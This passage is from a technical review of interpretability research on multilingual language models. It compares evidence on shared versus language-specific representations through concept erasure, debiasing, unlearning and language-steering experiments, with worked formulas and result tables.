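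Subtraction produces 80 per cent of the shift that the Spanish direction would, and the swap produces 64 per cent. The result of erasure depends on the measure. The verb score falls by 64 per cent, so the model's behaviour changes considerably, but a new probe can still tell Spanish singulars from plurals every time. Gonen and colleagues used new probes, the measure on which partial sharing looks most like no sharing.

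Partial sharing predicts little unless it specifies what determines the overlap, and its supporters differ on that. Boguraev and colleagues found more transfer between languages with similar syntax. They also found that the same "hub" languages tended to be both good sources and good recipients of transfer, although they had expected languages with plenty of training text to be good sources and those with little to be good recipients. For two of the three constructions, the amount of text mattered little. They call this suggestive because it comes from 7 to 13 languages in one model.

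Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the opposite pattern for a different property. They studied the direction that separates a model's default assistant state from its states when it plays other characters. Languages with more web text had directions more closely aligned with the English one, and linguistic closeness did not explain the trend. Chinese was an exception, since it has plenty of web text but its direction was unlike the others. Yoo and colleagues suggest that training text may portray assistants and AI systems differently across languages, so the model learns somewhat different assistants.

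Both findings could be right if similarity matters for grammar and training data matters for character. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* adds another possible factor, whether a language visibly marks agreement on its verbs, and argues that researchers should ask when models use the same machinery for different languages rather than whether they do.

### English at the centre

English makes up almost 90 per cent of the training text of Meta's Llama 2. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) asked whether the model uses English as an internal pivot. This would be an efficient use of data, because the model could convert a question into English, apply what it had learned from its English training text, and convert the answer back. Researchers often get better answers when they do the first step explicitly, by translating prompts into English before giving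 them to a model.

Wendler and colleagues looked for a hidden pivot with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to show what word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama 2 translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the lens gave "flower" at the middle layers and 花 at the last layers.

Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to their equivalents in other languages, so the model need not be translating into English and working from the translation. Much of each activation also lay in directions that barely affect the choice of the next word, which the logit lens cannot detect. They therefore describe the model's common language as concepts biased towards English.

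Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend a stronger version. They consider three possibilities: a space centred on English or whichever language dominates training, a neutral space, and a space specific to the input language. In open-ended writing, nouns and verbs often appeared in English in the middle layers. Their best argument is that English steering vectors generally worked better than those from other languages, even the language the model was reading and writing. If the space were neutral, vectors from different languages should work about equally well.

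The wider evidence is mixed. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work in which injecting English representations improved performance, as expected if English is a pivot, but also work in which shared representations were largely independent of the mix of languages in training. Schut and colleagues' account may also apply more to vocabulary than to grammar. Most English verbs have only two present-tense forms, so an English representation offers little help in choosing among a Spanish verb's six. In their own study, articles and prepositions seldom passed through English in the two models trained on the most languages.

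### Caution about method

The fourth answer is about the evidence rather than the model. An edit can remove too little, disturb too much, or succeed for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis, and any of these can produce a result that looks like one of those above.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Beyond Accuracy* by separating three questions that researchers often treat as one: whether a subspace captures a property, whether deleting it removes the property, and whether the edit improves behaviour. They tested subspaces meant to encode a text's language. The subspaces captured part of the difference between translations, but probes could still identify the language almost perfectly after the researchers deleted them. Some edits improved the model's performance in mathematics, mostly while it drifted away from the language of the question. Writing the prompt's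 worked examples in English or Chinese produced similar gains without any edit. From accuracy alone, a researcher might have concluded that the edit had exposed a shared capacity for reasoning.

Evidence for an English centre has a related weakness. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same activations with different methods and got different languages. The logit lens showed more English than a method that compares activations with those typical of each language. Brinkmann and colleagues also report, from informal observation, that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the model's output text.

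Convincing tests are still possible. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a close match between the loss of number information in BERT and the loss of correct agreement as strong evidence that the model uses that information. Nguyen and colleagues count an edit as successful only if it reverses the negation, the output is coherent and in the requested language, and the rest of the meaning is unchanged. Shared machinery can meet that standard in at least some cases.

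### Predictions compared

The table gives each answer in a fairly strong form. The last column lists what could produce a misleading result.

| Test | Shared machinery | Partial sharing | English at the centre | Caution about method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | An edit from any language removes the property in all | The property weakens elsewhere but stays readable | English edits work most widely | Leftover information or general damage |
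| Language switching | The language changes and the meaning stays | Mostly the same, with losses for language-specific concepts | The same, with a tendency to slip into English | Apparent gains in skill that come from answering in another language |
| Concept patching | Works between any two languages | Works best where representations overlap most | Works between any two languages, through an English-like concept | The patch carries over more than the concept |
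| Agreement edits | Transfer at nearly full strength | Transfer weakens as languages differ more | No firm prediction where English lacks the distinction | A learned direction that promotes particular words |
| Behavioural steering | Vectors from all languages work about equally | The target language's own vector works best | English vectors work best | Differences in vector strength or fluency |
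| Asymmetry between source languages | None beyond noise | Depends on overlap and on how strongly each language carries the property | English is the best source | Some languages give cleaner estimates |

### Where the predictions coincide

*When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes an account on which much recent work converges, in which the model maps the input language into a shared concept space, processes the concept there, and maps the result into the output language. Concept patching should work whether that space is neutral or leans towards English, so it cannot easily distinguish the two. Switching the output language has the same limitation, and so does the averaging experiment. If the model turned *Buch* and *libro* into nearly the same English-like representation of a book, their average would also be English-like and just as easy to translate. Dumas and colleagues therefore have good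 evidence against entangled concepts, but not against an English centre.

Steering looks more decisive, because Schut and colleagues derive different predictions from a neutral and an English-centred space. But if the model reads a property along the target language's own direction, an English vector's effect, relative to that of the target's own vector, is

$$\cos\theta \times \frac{\lVert v_{\text{English}}\rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{target}}\rVert}$$

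where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and the fraction compares their lengths. With a cosine of 0.8 and an English vector 1.5 times as long, the result is 1.2. English would then work better than the target language's own vector even though the two languages only partly shared the property. To rule this out, researchers have to equalise the lengths or tune the strength separately for each language. A neutral space could also favour English if the model handled English text more reliably and so gave a less noisy vector.

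Yoo and colleagues gave every direction the same length, then scaled it to the typical size of activations in the language they were steering. They found that a language's own direction had slightly more effect than the English one, which fits partial sharing better. But they steered a model's persona, whereas Schut and colleagues steered the topic of a sentence and used different models, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

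Gonen and colleagues could erase gender within each language, so the failure across languages is probably not due to a weak method. But their English, French and Spanish biographies were not translations of one another, so some of the directions that seem specific to one language could reflect differences between the texts. Erasing gender from a second, unrelated collection of English biographies would show how much the choice of texts matters.

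Tests that leave English out would be more informative about its role. Researchers could transfer an edit from French to German, or choose a distinction that English lacks, such as the grammatical gender of ordinary nouns. They could also study a model trained mainly on Chinese, where the hypothesis of Schut and colleagues predicts that Chinese would have the central role. To distinguish full from partial sharing, they could check whether transferred edits become less effective, relative to edits derived from the target language itself, as the two languages become less similar.

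The milder forms of the four answers are largely compatible. Three studies co-authored by Chris Wendler, on English in Llama 2, on patching and on grammatical features, all allow for shared concepts with some bias towards English. The swaps by Boguraev and colleagues support both common machinery and varying degrees of sharing. The strong forms do conflict. A model cannot both translate everything into English and work in a neutral space at the same layer, and a property cannot be fully shared if Spanish has directions for it that English lacks.

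## Does removing a concept found in one language remove it in another?

A linear probe trained to detect gender from mBERT's activations in one language also works in others, but erasing gender using one language mostly fails to remove it in another. Gonen and colleagues showed this with short biographies from the web, about 256,000 in English and 42,000 to 47,000 each in French and Spanish. The gender labels came from names and pronouns in the text. For each biography, they averaged mBERT's last-layer activations over all tokens, then trained linear probes on these averages.

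They then ran 100 rounds of INLP in each language, which gave 100 perpendicular directions that together form that language's gender subspace. They erased each subspace from the biographies in all three languages and tested whether a probe could still recover gender. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent.

| Biographies tested | Always guessing the majority | Probe trained on English / French / Spanish | Probe after English / French / Spanish erasure |
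|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7 | 99.3 / 98.1 / 97.3 | 53.7 / 97.6 / 98.1 |
| French | 71.5 | 96.0 / 97.5 / 94.6 | 95.1 / 71.4 / 94.9 |
| Spanish | 72.6 | 84.0 / 84.1 / 86.0 | 82.8 / 82.6 / 72.5 |

On English biographies, a gender probe trained on French is only about one point less accurate than one trained on English. Erasing gender within a language reduces the probe's accuracy to the majority rate, but after erasure in Spanish, a probe still predicts gender in English with 98.1 per cent accuracy. Accuracy in predicting the person's profession falls by 2 to 6 points after erasure in the same language, presumably because gender and profession are correlated, and by at most 0.7 points after erasure in another.

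Spanish is a partial exception. A Spanish probe starts only 13 points above the majority rate, and English erasure removes about 3 of them. Spanish erasure removes about 1 of 46 points in English. The table has no comparison with 100 random directions, so some of these small losses may have nothing to do with gender.

Gonen and colleagues attribute the pattern to a few strong gender directions that the languages share and many weaker ones that they don't. Two further analyses support this. In the first, they kept only the part of each English activation that lay in the English gender subspace, removed whatever lay in the French one, and measured how much variance remained. None would remain if the two subspaces were identical, and all of it would if they were perpendicular. Some did, but less than when they removed a random subspace of the same size.

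The second analysis compared individual directions. INLP finds the most predictive direction first. The first English and first French directions had a cosine similarity of 0.777, the second pair 0.597 and the third 0.453, the three highest values among all 10,000 pairs. The average absolute similarity was 0.037, close to the roughly 0.03 expected from random directions in 768 dimensions. The first two or three classifiers were also about as accurate in another language as in their own, but later ones did much worse.

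Even the best match is fairly loose. Removing only the first English direction would leave about 63 per cent of the first French direction's length.

### One shared axis and one private axis per language

Adding random variation to the earlier three-coordinate model of number is enough to reproduce these results. The first coordinate now carries gender in both languages, the second only in English and the third only in French. English biographies of women centre on $(2, 1.5, 0)$ and French ones on $(2, 0, 1.5)$, with biographies of men centred on the opposite points. Each coordinate varies independently around these centres with a standard deviation of 1.

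The best English probe has weights $w = (2, 1.5, 0)$. On biographies with centre $m$, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot m}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations. For English, $w \cdot m = 6.25$ and $\lVert w \rVert = 2.5$, so accuracy is $\Phi(2.5)$, or 99.4 per cent. For French, $w \cdot m$ is 4, which gives $\Phi(1.6)$, or 94.5 per cent. The probe transfers because the shared axis does most of the work.

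Erasing the English gender subspace sets the first two coordinates to zero. English women and men then both centre on $(0,0,0)$, and no probe can tell them apart better than chance. But French women centre on $(0, 0, 1.5)$ and French men on $(0, 0, -1.5)$, so a probe that uses the third coordinate is right 93.3 per cent of the time.

The erasure removed the stronger of the two French signals, but French accuracy fell only 6 points, from 99.4 per cent. Accuracy near 100 per cent is a poor measure of how much an edit removed, so the table above probably understates how much gender information the languages share.

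It also can't show whether mBERT uses that information. Suppose a model chose between *il* and *elle* using only the first coordinate. English erasure would ruin its French pronouns, but a probe would still read gender 93 per cent of the time. The probe would give the same result if the model used only the third coordinate, even though the erasure would then leave its pronouns untouched. Gonen and colleagues measured only what a probe could read from an average over a whole biography, and mBERT never uses that average in its own computation.

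### Debiasing and the model's own predictions

Debiasing studies come closer to testing whether models use the structure their languages share. In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) also studied mBERT, in English, French, German and Dutch. Their test sentences come in pairs, one of which expresses a stereotype about gender, race or religion more strongly. An unbiased model should rate the more stereotyped sentence as more likely in half the pairs, and the bias score is how far the model's percentage is from 50.

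Their best method, SentenceDebias, collects sentences that differ in words such as *he* and *she*, finds the main directions along which their activations vary, and projects these out of the last layer. Removing the directions found in English lowered the bias score from 17.7 to 15.1 in Dutch, from 9.3 to 6.6 in German and from 11.1 to 10.0 in French. INLP trained on English lowered the Dutch score to 14.0 and the German score to 7.5, but slightly raised the French one. Averaged over all combinations of languages, SentenceDebias reduced bias by 13 per cent and INLP by 1 per cent.

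These effects are small and were measured on only three sets of 40 sentence pairs. The score also depends on distance from 50 per cent, which can grow again if erasure pushes the model past 50 towards the less stereotyped sentences. Reusens and colleagues saw this often when they debiased and tested in the same language. A weak edit from another language can therefore look better than a strong one from the language being tested.

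Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, found larger effects in XLM-R. For each type of bias, they found a single direction using English and projected it out of the last layer. Their bias score, which measures how much the model's probabilities change when a sentence mentions a different group, fell by 22 per cent in English, 23 in Indonesian, 24 in Russian, 34 in Thai and 38 in Chinese. Two methods that retrained the model on English text transferred less well. The better one reduced bias by 13 per cent in English but only 4 to 6 per cent in the other languages.

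It is odd that an English direction works better in Thai than in English. A model that became less sensitive to every change of wording would also score lower. Zhou and Lu attribute another model's low score in Thai to its poor grasp of Thai. Neither study's main comparison includes a random direction, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact sizes of the effects.

Even so, the direction of the results fits the geometry that Gonen and colleagues found. SentenceDebias removes only the leading directions, which languages share most. Also, unlike a new probe's accuracy, a bias score responds to any weakening of the model's preference.

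Nguyen and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments on negation in six generative models. While a model translated a sentence, they subtracted the English negation direction from the activations of the source text. Across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese sources, 77 to 99 per cent of negated sentences were translated as affirmative with the rest of their meaning intact. Subtracting random directions of the same length had this effect on 0 to 8 per cent. In three of the models, subtracting the English direction also removed negation from 88 to 99 per cent of Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian sentences.

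But subtracting a direction is different from erasing it, and at these strengths subtraction can make partial sharing look complete. The direction is a difference in means, so subtracting it once should move a typical English sentence to the affirmative side. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted it two, four or six times. The cosines between different languages' directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. If the directions are equally long, subtracting the English one just twice moves a sentence in another language between 0.96 and 1.64 times the required distance along that language's own direction.

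### Forgetting a fact in several languages

*Unlearning* changes a model's weights so that it stops giving certain answers. Most multilingual studies use translations of TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach the model all the answers, then try to remove those about a few authors.

Unlearning facts in one language affects other languages to widely varying degrees. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in English, and it then answered 93 per cent of the English questions about the chosen authors correctly. Unlearning in English lowered this by 90 points, unlearning in German by 17 and unlearning in Chinese by 7. When they taught the model the facts in Turkish instead, it could answer only 11 per cent of those questions in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its accuracy in Turkish by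 55 points. The English unlearning presumably changed something that the Turkish answers depended on.

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, found that forgetting stayed mostly within the language used for unlearning, with some spread between languages of similar syntax. They had taught Aya-Expanse 8B the facts in all ten of their languages, so the model may have stored a separate copy for each. By contrast, *Targeted Angular Reversal of Weights (TARS) for Knowledge Removal* (2024) edited the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to remove the English concept "dog", and the model lost the French and German words as well, though this result covers only one concept, and a common one.

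Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, separated shared from private structure directly. Their method finds a small subspace of the weights that stores the facts to be forgotten and projects it out. They compared these subspaces across languages, took the overlap as the shared part, and called what remained in each language its residual. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, while its general performance stayed strong. Removing one language's residual made the model forget them only in that language, where general performance fell modestly, and had little effect on the other languages.

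Lizzo and Heck measure forgetting by the p-value of a test for a difference between two models' answers, and count values above 0.1 as success. They describe the comparison model as the original one, but untouched models score close to zero, which makes sense only if the comparison is with a model that never learned the facts. A high p-value also means only that the test found no difference. The experiment would be more convincing if it also removed an equally large random part of the weights for comparison.

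Unlearning from one language gave less consistent results in the same study. In Llama 3, English unlearning passed the test in Spanish and Italian (0.197 and 0.249) but failed in Hindi (0.040), unless the Hindi was written in Latin letters (0.174). Unlearning in Hindi script failed in English (0.002). *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents the same figures as evidence that forgetting depends on the language of the question. Lizzo and Heck also report that most other methods fail to transfer, but those methods failed even when unlearning and testing were both in English, so their failure in Spanish is not evidence about whether the languages share structure.

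Other methods are worse at confining forgetting to the intended languages. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested six of them on Llama 3.1 8B in ten languages. When the aim was to remove facts in every language, the facts remained in some. When the aim was to remove them in only one, the effect spread to others. The edits also damaged closely related facts that the model was supposed to keep, even when its scores on general multilingual benchmarks barely changed.

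### Why weight edits reach further

Lizzo and Heck's shared subspace seems to succeed where the English gender subspace failed, but they derived it from all the languages together, whereas Gonen and colleagues used one language at a time. It is fairer to compare Gonen and colleagues' result with unlearning from a single language, which also transfers unevenly.

The two cases also differ in where the model gets the information. A French biography indicates a person's gender through pronouns, adjectives and job titles, so gender enters the activations at many positions. A question about an invented author doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to get it from its weights, and editing them can cut off the only source.

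Shared and private parts also seem to combine differently for gender and for facts. Gender stays readable as long as either part remains. In Lizzo and Heck's experiment, removing either part was enough to make the model lose the facts in a language, which suggests that it needs both parts to recall them.

The remaining difference is in the scoring. A new probe can learn to use whatever information an edit leaves behind, but the model's later layers still use the directions they learned in training. A model can therefore stop giving an answer that its activations still contain. Xiang and colleagues found signs of this. Unlearning changed the late layers most and left the similarity between languages in the early and middle layers largely intact. They then made the model unlearn a different set of authors in English, recorded how its activations shifted, and subtracted that shift from the activations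 of the original unlearned model. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma 2, and it helped to some extent in every language tested. Random directions restored much less. These figures are upper bounds, because they tuned the strength of the subtraction on the forgotten questions. They also did not test the subspace method that Lizzo and Heck used.

### A test with French pronouns

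The obvious next step after the gender experiment is to fit LEACE to a concept in one language and measure the model's output in another. No published study appears to have done this. Recent multilingual studies have instead used LEACE to erase information about which language the input is in, as in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) and *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026).

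The LEACE formula already predicts what a probe would find. Write $\delta_E$ and $\delta_F$ for the differences between the class means in English and French, and $\Sigma$ for the English covariance matrix. After English erasure, the French difference becomes

$$\delta_F' = \delta_F - \frac{\delta_E^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta_F}{\delta_E^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta_E}\,\delta_E$$

This is zero only if the two differences are parallel. In the three-coordinate example they aren't, and a new probe would predict French gender with 97.3 per cent accuracy, which is higher than after removing the whole English subspace. Probing would almost certainly show again that the removal had failed, so the test has to measure which words the model produces.

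Boguraev and colleagues have suitable sentences. After "Mary lied because" a model should favour *she*, and after "James lied because" it should favour *he*. French equivalents would be *Marie a menti parce qu'* and *Jean a menti parce qu'*, followed by *elle* or *il*. Let $G$ be the log-odds of *elle* over *il* after *Marie*, minus the same log-odds after *Jean*. The researcher would fit one eraser on English sentences and another on their French translations, apply each to the French prompts from the name onwards, and compute

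$$T = \frac{G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{English eraser}}}{G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{French eraser}}}$$

A value near 1 would mean that erasing the English direction affects French pronouns as much as erasing the French one does. The researcher would then erase only what remains of the French direction after removing its overlap with the English one. Using translations would keep the researcher from mistaking differences between the texts for differences between the languages.

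| English erasure | Erasure of the private French part | What it would mean for French pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the preference | Little effect | The model uses the shared direction, and the leftover information is unused |
| Little effect | Removes the preference | The shared direction is readable but unused |
| Weakens it | Weakens it | The model adds up both |
| Removes it | Removes it | The model needs both |
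| Little effect | Little effect, but both together remove it | Either is enough |

To see how much of the change is general damage, the researcher can compare it with the effect of random edits that move the activations equally far, and check that French verbs still agree in number. The researcher should also repeat the test with concept scrubbing, so that the model can't rebuild gender from the name at a later layer. If even the French eraser leaves $G$ unchanged, $T$ is meaningless.

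## Does changing the language vector switch the language and keep the meaning?

Instead of erasing a concept such as gender, researchers can leave it alone and change the language. If an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the mean activation over a large amount of French text should contain mainly the French part, because the concepts vary from sentence to sentence and largely average out. Exchanging one language's mean for another's,

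$$h' = h - \mu_{\text{English}} + \mu_{\text{French}}$$

should then turn the activation for *dog* into one for *chien*.

For a swap of language vectors to work, the model has to use the vector to choose its output language. The rest of the representation also has to carry the meaning in a form the model can express in the new language. Running a language classifier on the output can show that the model uses the vector. Showing that the meaning survives requires checking the content, such as whether a word is the right translation or an answer is correct. Most studies have measured the language far more thoroughly than the content.

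### Word vectors and encoder models

In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried the exchange on the vectors that mBERT stores for the words in its vocabulary. The model uses these vectors both to represent input words and to score possible outputs. For each language, they averaged the stored vectors of words drawn at random from transcripts of TED talks. To translate an English word, they subtracted the English average from its vector, added the target language's average, and ranked the whole vocabulary by how well each word matched the result. They tested about 2,850 word pairs, from English into 11 languages. The table shows how often the right translation ranked near the top.

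| Method | First | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored vector, unchanged | 3.6% | 24.4% | 57.5% |
| Stored vector, language means exchanged | 10.5% | 46.3% | 73.7% |
| Asking mBERT in a sentence | 44.9% | 70.3% | 84.5% |

The last row is from prompting mBERT with an English sentence that names the word and the target language and leaves a blank for the translation. This method uses the whole network, so it isn't surprising that it does much better than a single vector addition.

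The exchange almost triples the number of correct translations, but it doesn't favour the correct word. Write $e_w$ for the stored vector of word $w$. The score of $w$ after the shift is

$$(e_{dog} - \mu_{\text{English}} + \mu_{\text{French}}) \cdot e_w = e_{dog} \cdot e_w + (\mu_{\text{French}} - \mu_{\text{English}}) \cdot e_w$$

The second term does not depend on *dog*. It gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty according to how French or English its vector looks. Suppose the original scores are 9 for *dogs*, 8 for *cat*, 7 for *chien* and 3 for *crayon* (French for "pencil"), and the shift adds 2 to French words and takes 2 from English ones. *Chien* now comes first with 9, although the shift added just as much to *crayon*.

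The evidence for shared meaning therefore comes from the first term. The vector for *chien* already resembled the one for *dog* more than the vector for *crayon* did, and the shift only removed competition from English words. Because no layer of mBERT processed the edited vector, the result describes how the model's vocabulary is arranged and is closer to a probing result than a causal one.

Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence about meaning. Gonen and colleagues used INLP to erase language information from both the vocabulary vectors and mBERT's last-layer activations for words in English sentences. The share of English words among the 50 most likely predictions fell from 77 to 33 per cent. The top ten predictions stayed almost as close in meaning to the original word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.47 before. For *sometimes*, the new predictions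 included the Spanish *ocasionalmente*. However, the test was easy because the original word was still in the sentence, so mBERT did not have to guess it.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, edited activations inside the network, one layer of XLM-R at a time, in 88 languages. They combined the exchange of means with a projection. For text in language $A$ and an intended language $B$,

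$$h' = V_B V_B^{\top}(h - \mu_A) + \mu_B$$

where the columns of $V_B$ are the directions along which activations for $B$ vary most, typically about 335 of the 768. The projection discards whatever lies outside them. Before the edit, 10 per cent of the predicted tokens belonged to the vocabulary of the intended language, mostly because vocabularies overlap. Afterwards 47 per cent did, while the share from the original language fell from 75 to 21 per cent. This is causal evidence that XLM-R uses the language part. It contains no evidence about meaning, because any French token counted as a success, whether or not it fitted the sentence.

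Chang and colleagues also found evidence that languages share structure. When they projected one language's activations in XLM-R's middle layers onto the directions along which another language's activations vary, keeping the original mean, the model's predictions became only moderately worse. So languages vary along much the same directions once their means are removed. But two languages could fill the same subspace and still assign different meanings to its directions. For example, the plural could correspond to one direction in French and another in Korean.

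### The correct word and a random word

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether pushing a model's activation towards a language favours the correct translation over other words in that language. They masked the last word of a sentence such as "I ate a cherry" and used AlterRep to push the masked word's last-layer activation across the boundary between English and Spanish. Then they compared the change in probability for the translation, *cereza*, with the change for a random Spanish word such as *lápiz*.

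In mBERT, the translation and the random word each became more likely in 98 per cent of cases. In XLM-R, each became more likely in 92 per cent. The probability of words from a third language changed little on average. The researchers repeated the test with factual statements in which the masked word was the answer. The correct answer had a small advantage in XLM-R, becoming more likely in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for a random word. It had no advantage in mBERT.

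The models therefore use language information when they choose words, but changing that information shifts their preference for a language as a whole, as we would expect from the arithmetic above. This limits what we can conclude from the word translations in mBERT, because the rise from 3.6 to 10.5 per cent could come entirely from a general preference for the new language.

An equal rise isn't evidence against shared meaning, though. If language and concept are separate, changing the language should raise all Spanish words alike, and the unchanged concept should keep *cereza* ahead of *lápiz*. The test is therefore which Spanish word ranks first after the push. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, mBERT originally preferred *friend*, *house* and *dream* to fill the blank after "he came to a". After the push towards Spanish, its top choices included *la* ("the"), *son* ("are"),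 *del* ("of the") and *más* ("more"). If the concept had survived, *casa* or *amigo* would have been more natural. The push was strong, at three times the distance of a mirror image, so it may have overwhelmed a meaning that a gentler push would have preserved.

### Switching the language of whole answers

Generative models allow a fuller test, because researchers can read the whole answer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) compared the effects of language directions and random directions on seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, he found the main directions of variation in translated sentence pairs and kept the one that best separated the two languages. When he pushed a small Qwen model from English towards Chinese along this direction, 99.4 per cent of the characters it wrote were Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent after a random push of the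 same length. Pushing it from Chinese towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while a random push left it at 86.6 per cent.

This leaves little doubt that the later layers respond to the language direction itself. Srivastav also compared the content of steered and unsteered answers and tested the model on school science questions. Steering could switch the language while preserving meaning and accuracy, but steering too strongly or in an unsuitable layer made the answers drift or become repetitive.

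The broadest comparison of methods is *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which covers 32 languages. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as how to explain quantum computing or what a medieval knight would say at a banquet, and native speakers corrected the translations. The researchers put each question to a model in all 32 languages and tried to make it answer in one particular language. A classifier identified the language of each answer. A second model rated its relevance from 0 to 2, under instructions to ignore which language it was in. With $F$ for the share of answers in the intended language and $R$ for average relevance, both scaled from 0 to 100, the steering score is their harmonic mean:

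$$S = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a method that produces gibberish in the right language still scores low. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method at its best layer and strength.

| Method | Intended language ($F$) | Relevance ($R$) | Score ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
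| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the intended language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
| Probe direction | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

Language neurons are single coordinates in the network that are active mainly for one language. The researchers set the intended language's neurons to their typical values for that language and could also switch off the neurons for other languages. Linear discriminant analysis is another way of finding the direction that best separates two groups.

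Principal components did worst in *CLaS-Bench*, although Srivastav switched languages using the principal component that separated two languages. *CLaS-Bench* instead takes the 20 strongest components of the target language and amplifies whatever the current activation already has along them. This method never contrasts two languages, so it mostly distorts the text.

Whether these methods outperform prompting depends on the model. Llama often failed to follow the added instruction, and responded in English only 4 per cent of the time when told to. Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use, followed instructions much better, and the English instruction scored 90.2 on it, compared with 84.2 for language neurons and 83.1 for the difference in means.

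### Where the language vector fails

On Llama, the difference-in-means vector scored above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages, but 8.5 for Tibetan and 15.6 for Maltese. The two parts of the score show what went wrong. The table compares the vector with an instruction in English for the five languages where the vector did worst.

| Intended language | Vector: language / relevance | Instruction: language / relevance |
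|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 4.5 / 79.1 | 64.6 / 22.6 |
| Maltese | 8.7 / 72.9 | 94.8 / 53.8 |
| Georgian | 21.3 / 71.9 | 91.9 / 71.2 |
| Kazakh | 32.3 / 60.7 | 75.2 / 55.3 |
| Swahili | 51.7 / 48.0 | 95.8 / 74.5 |

With the Tibetan vector, the model usually gave a sensible answer in a language other than Tibetan. A vector that did nothing would score about 3 per cent for language, because one in 32 questions was already in Tibetan. The relevance score of 79 is therefore not evidence that meaning survives a switch into Tibetan, because the model hardly ever switched. The probe directions' average relevance of 85 should be read with the same caution, because it comes mostly from answers that never changed language.

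The model could write Georgian. When instructed to, it answered in Georgian 92 per cent of the time, and its answers were about as relevant as those it gave under the vector. For Tibetan, the model's limited ability may have been part of the problem, because relevance fell to 23 when it followed the instruction.

All five languages have relatively little training text, so a steering method that needs few resources would be most useful for them. But the researchers used the same layer and strength for every language, and a different layer or a greater strength might have worked for some of these five. The results don't show whether steering failed because the settings were badly chosen or because the model represents these languages less distinctly.

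### Why a good direction for reading can be poor for control

From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the language of a text with over 99 per cent accuracy. But steering with directions from the same kind of probe scored only 48.6, while steering with a plain difference in means scored 84.5. All the vectors had the same length at a given strength, so the gap must come mainly from their directions.

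A classifier looks for whatever separates two languages most reliably, which need not be where they differ most. If two languages have the same covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\delta$, the best linear classifier has weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Linear discriminant analysis uses the same formula. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives extra weight to coordinates that vary little within each language, even if the languages differ only modestly there.

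Take a model with two coordinates. French lies 3 units further along the first than English and 4 units further along the second, so $\delta = (3,4)$. Within each language the first coordinate has a variance of 0.1 and the second a variance of 4. The best classifier then has weights proportional to $(30,1)$ and practically ignores the second coordinate. Now push an English activation by 5 units, the full distance between the languages:

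- Along the difference in means, it moves by $(3,4)$ and arrives where French activations usually are.
- Along the classifier's direction, it moves by about $(5, 0.2)$. It overshoots on the first coordinate and has scarcely moved on the second.

If later layers use the second coordinate to set the output language, editing along the classifier's direction has almost no effect on the output, even though the classifier now predicts French with high confidence. LEACE avoids this problem because it edits along $\delta$.

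*CLaS-Bench* suggests another explanation, that trained classifiers overfit to peculiarities of their training text. The methods also differ in what they subtract, since the difference in means removes the language of the question and adds the intended one, whereas the probe separates the intended language from a mixture of others. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction will steer, but some probe directions worked very well, scoring 95.7 for English and 92.3 for Chinese, compared with 9.0 for Greek. In *CausalGym*'s tests on English grammar, swaps along probe directions did slightly better than swaps along differences in means.

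### Switching with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can isolate parts of a model's activation, called features, that are active almost only for one language. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for these features in two Gemma 2 models, using 1,000 translated sentence pairs per language. They chose the features whose average strength differed most between English and Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French. Raising one such feature at one layer switched the output language in up to 90 per cent of cases, and worked best in the middle and late layers.

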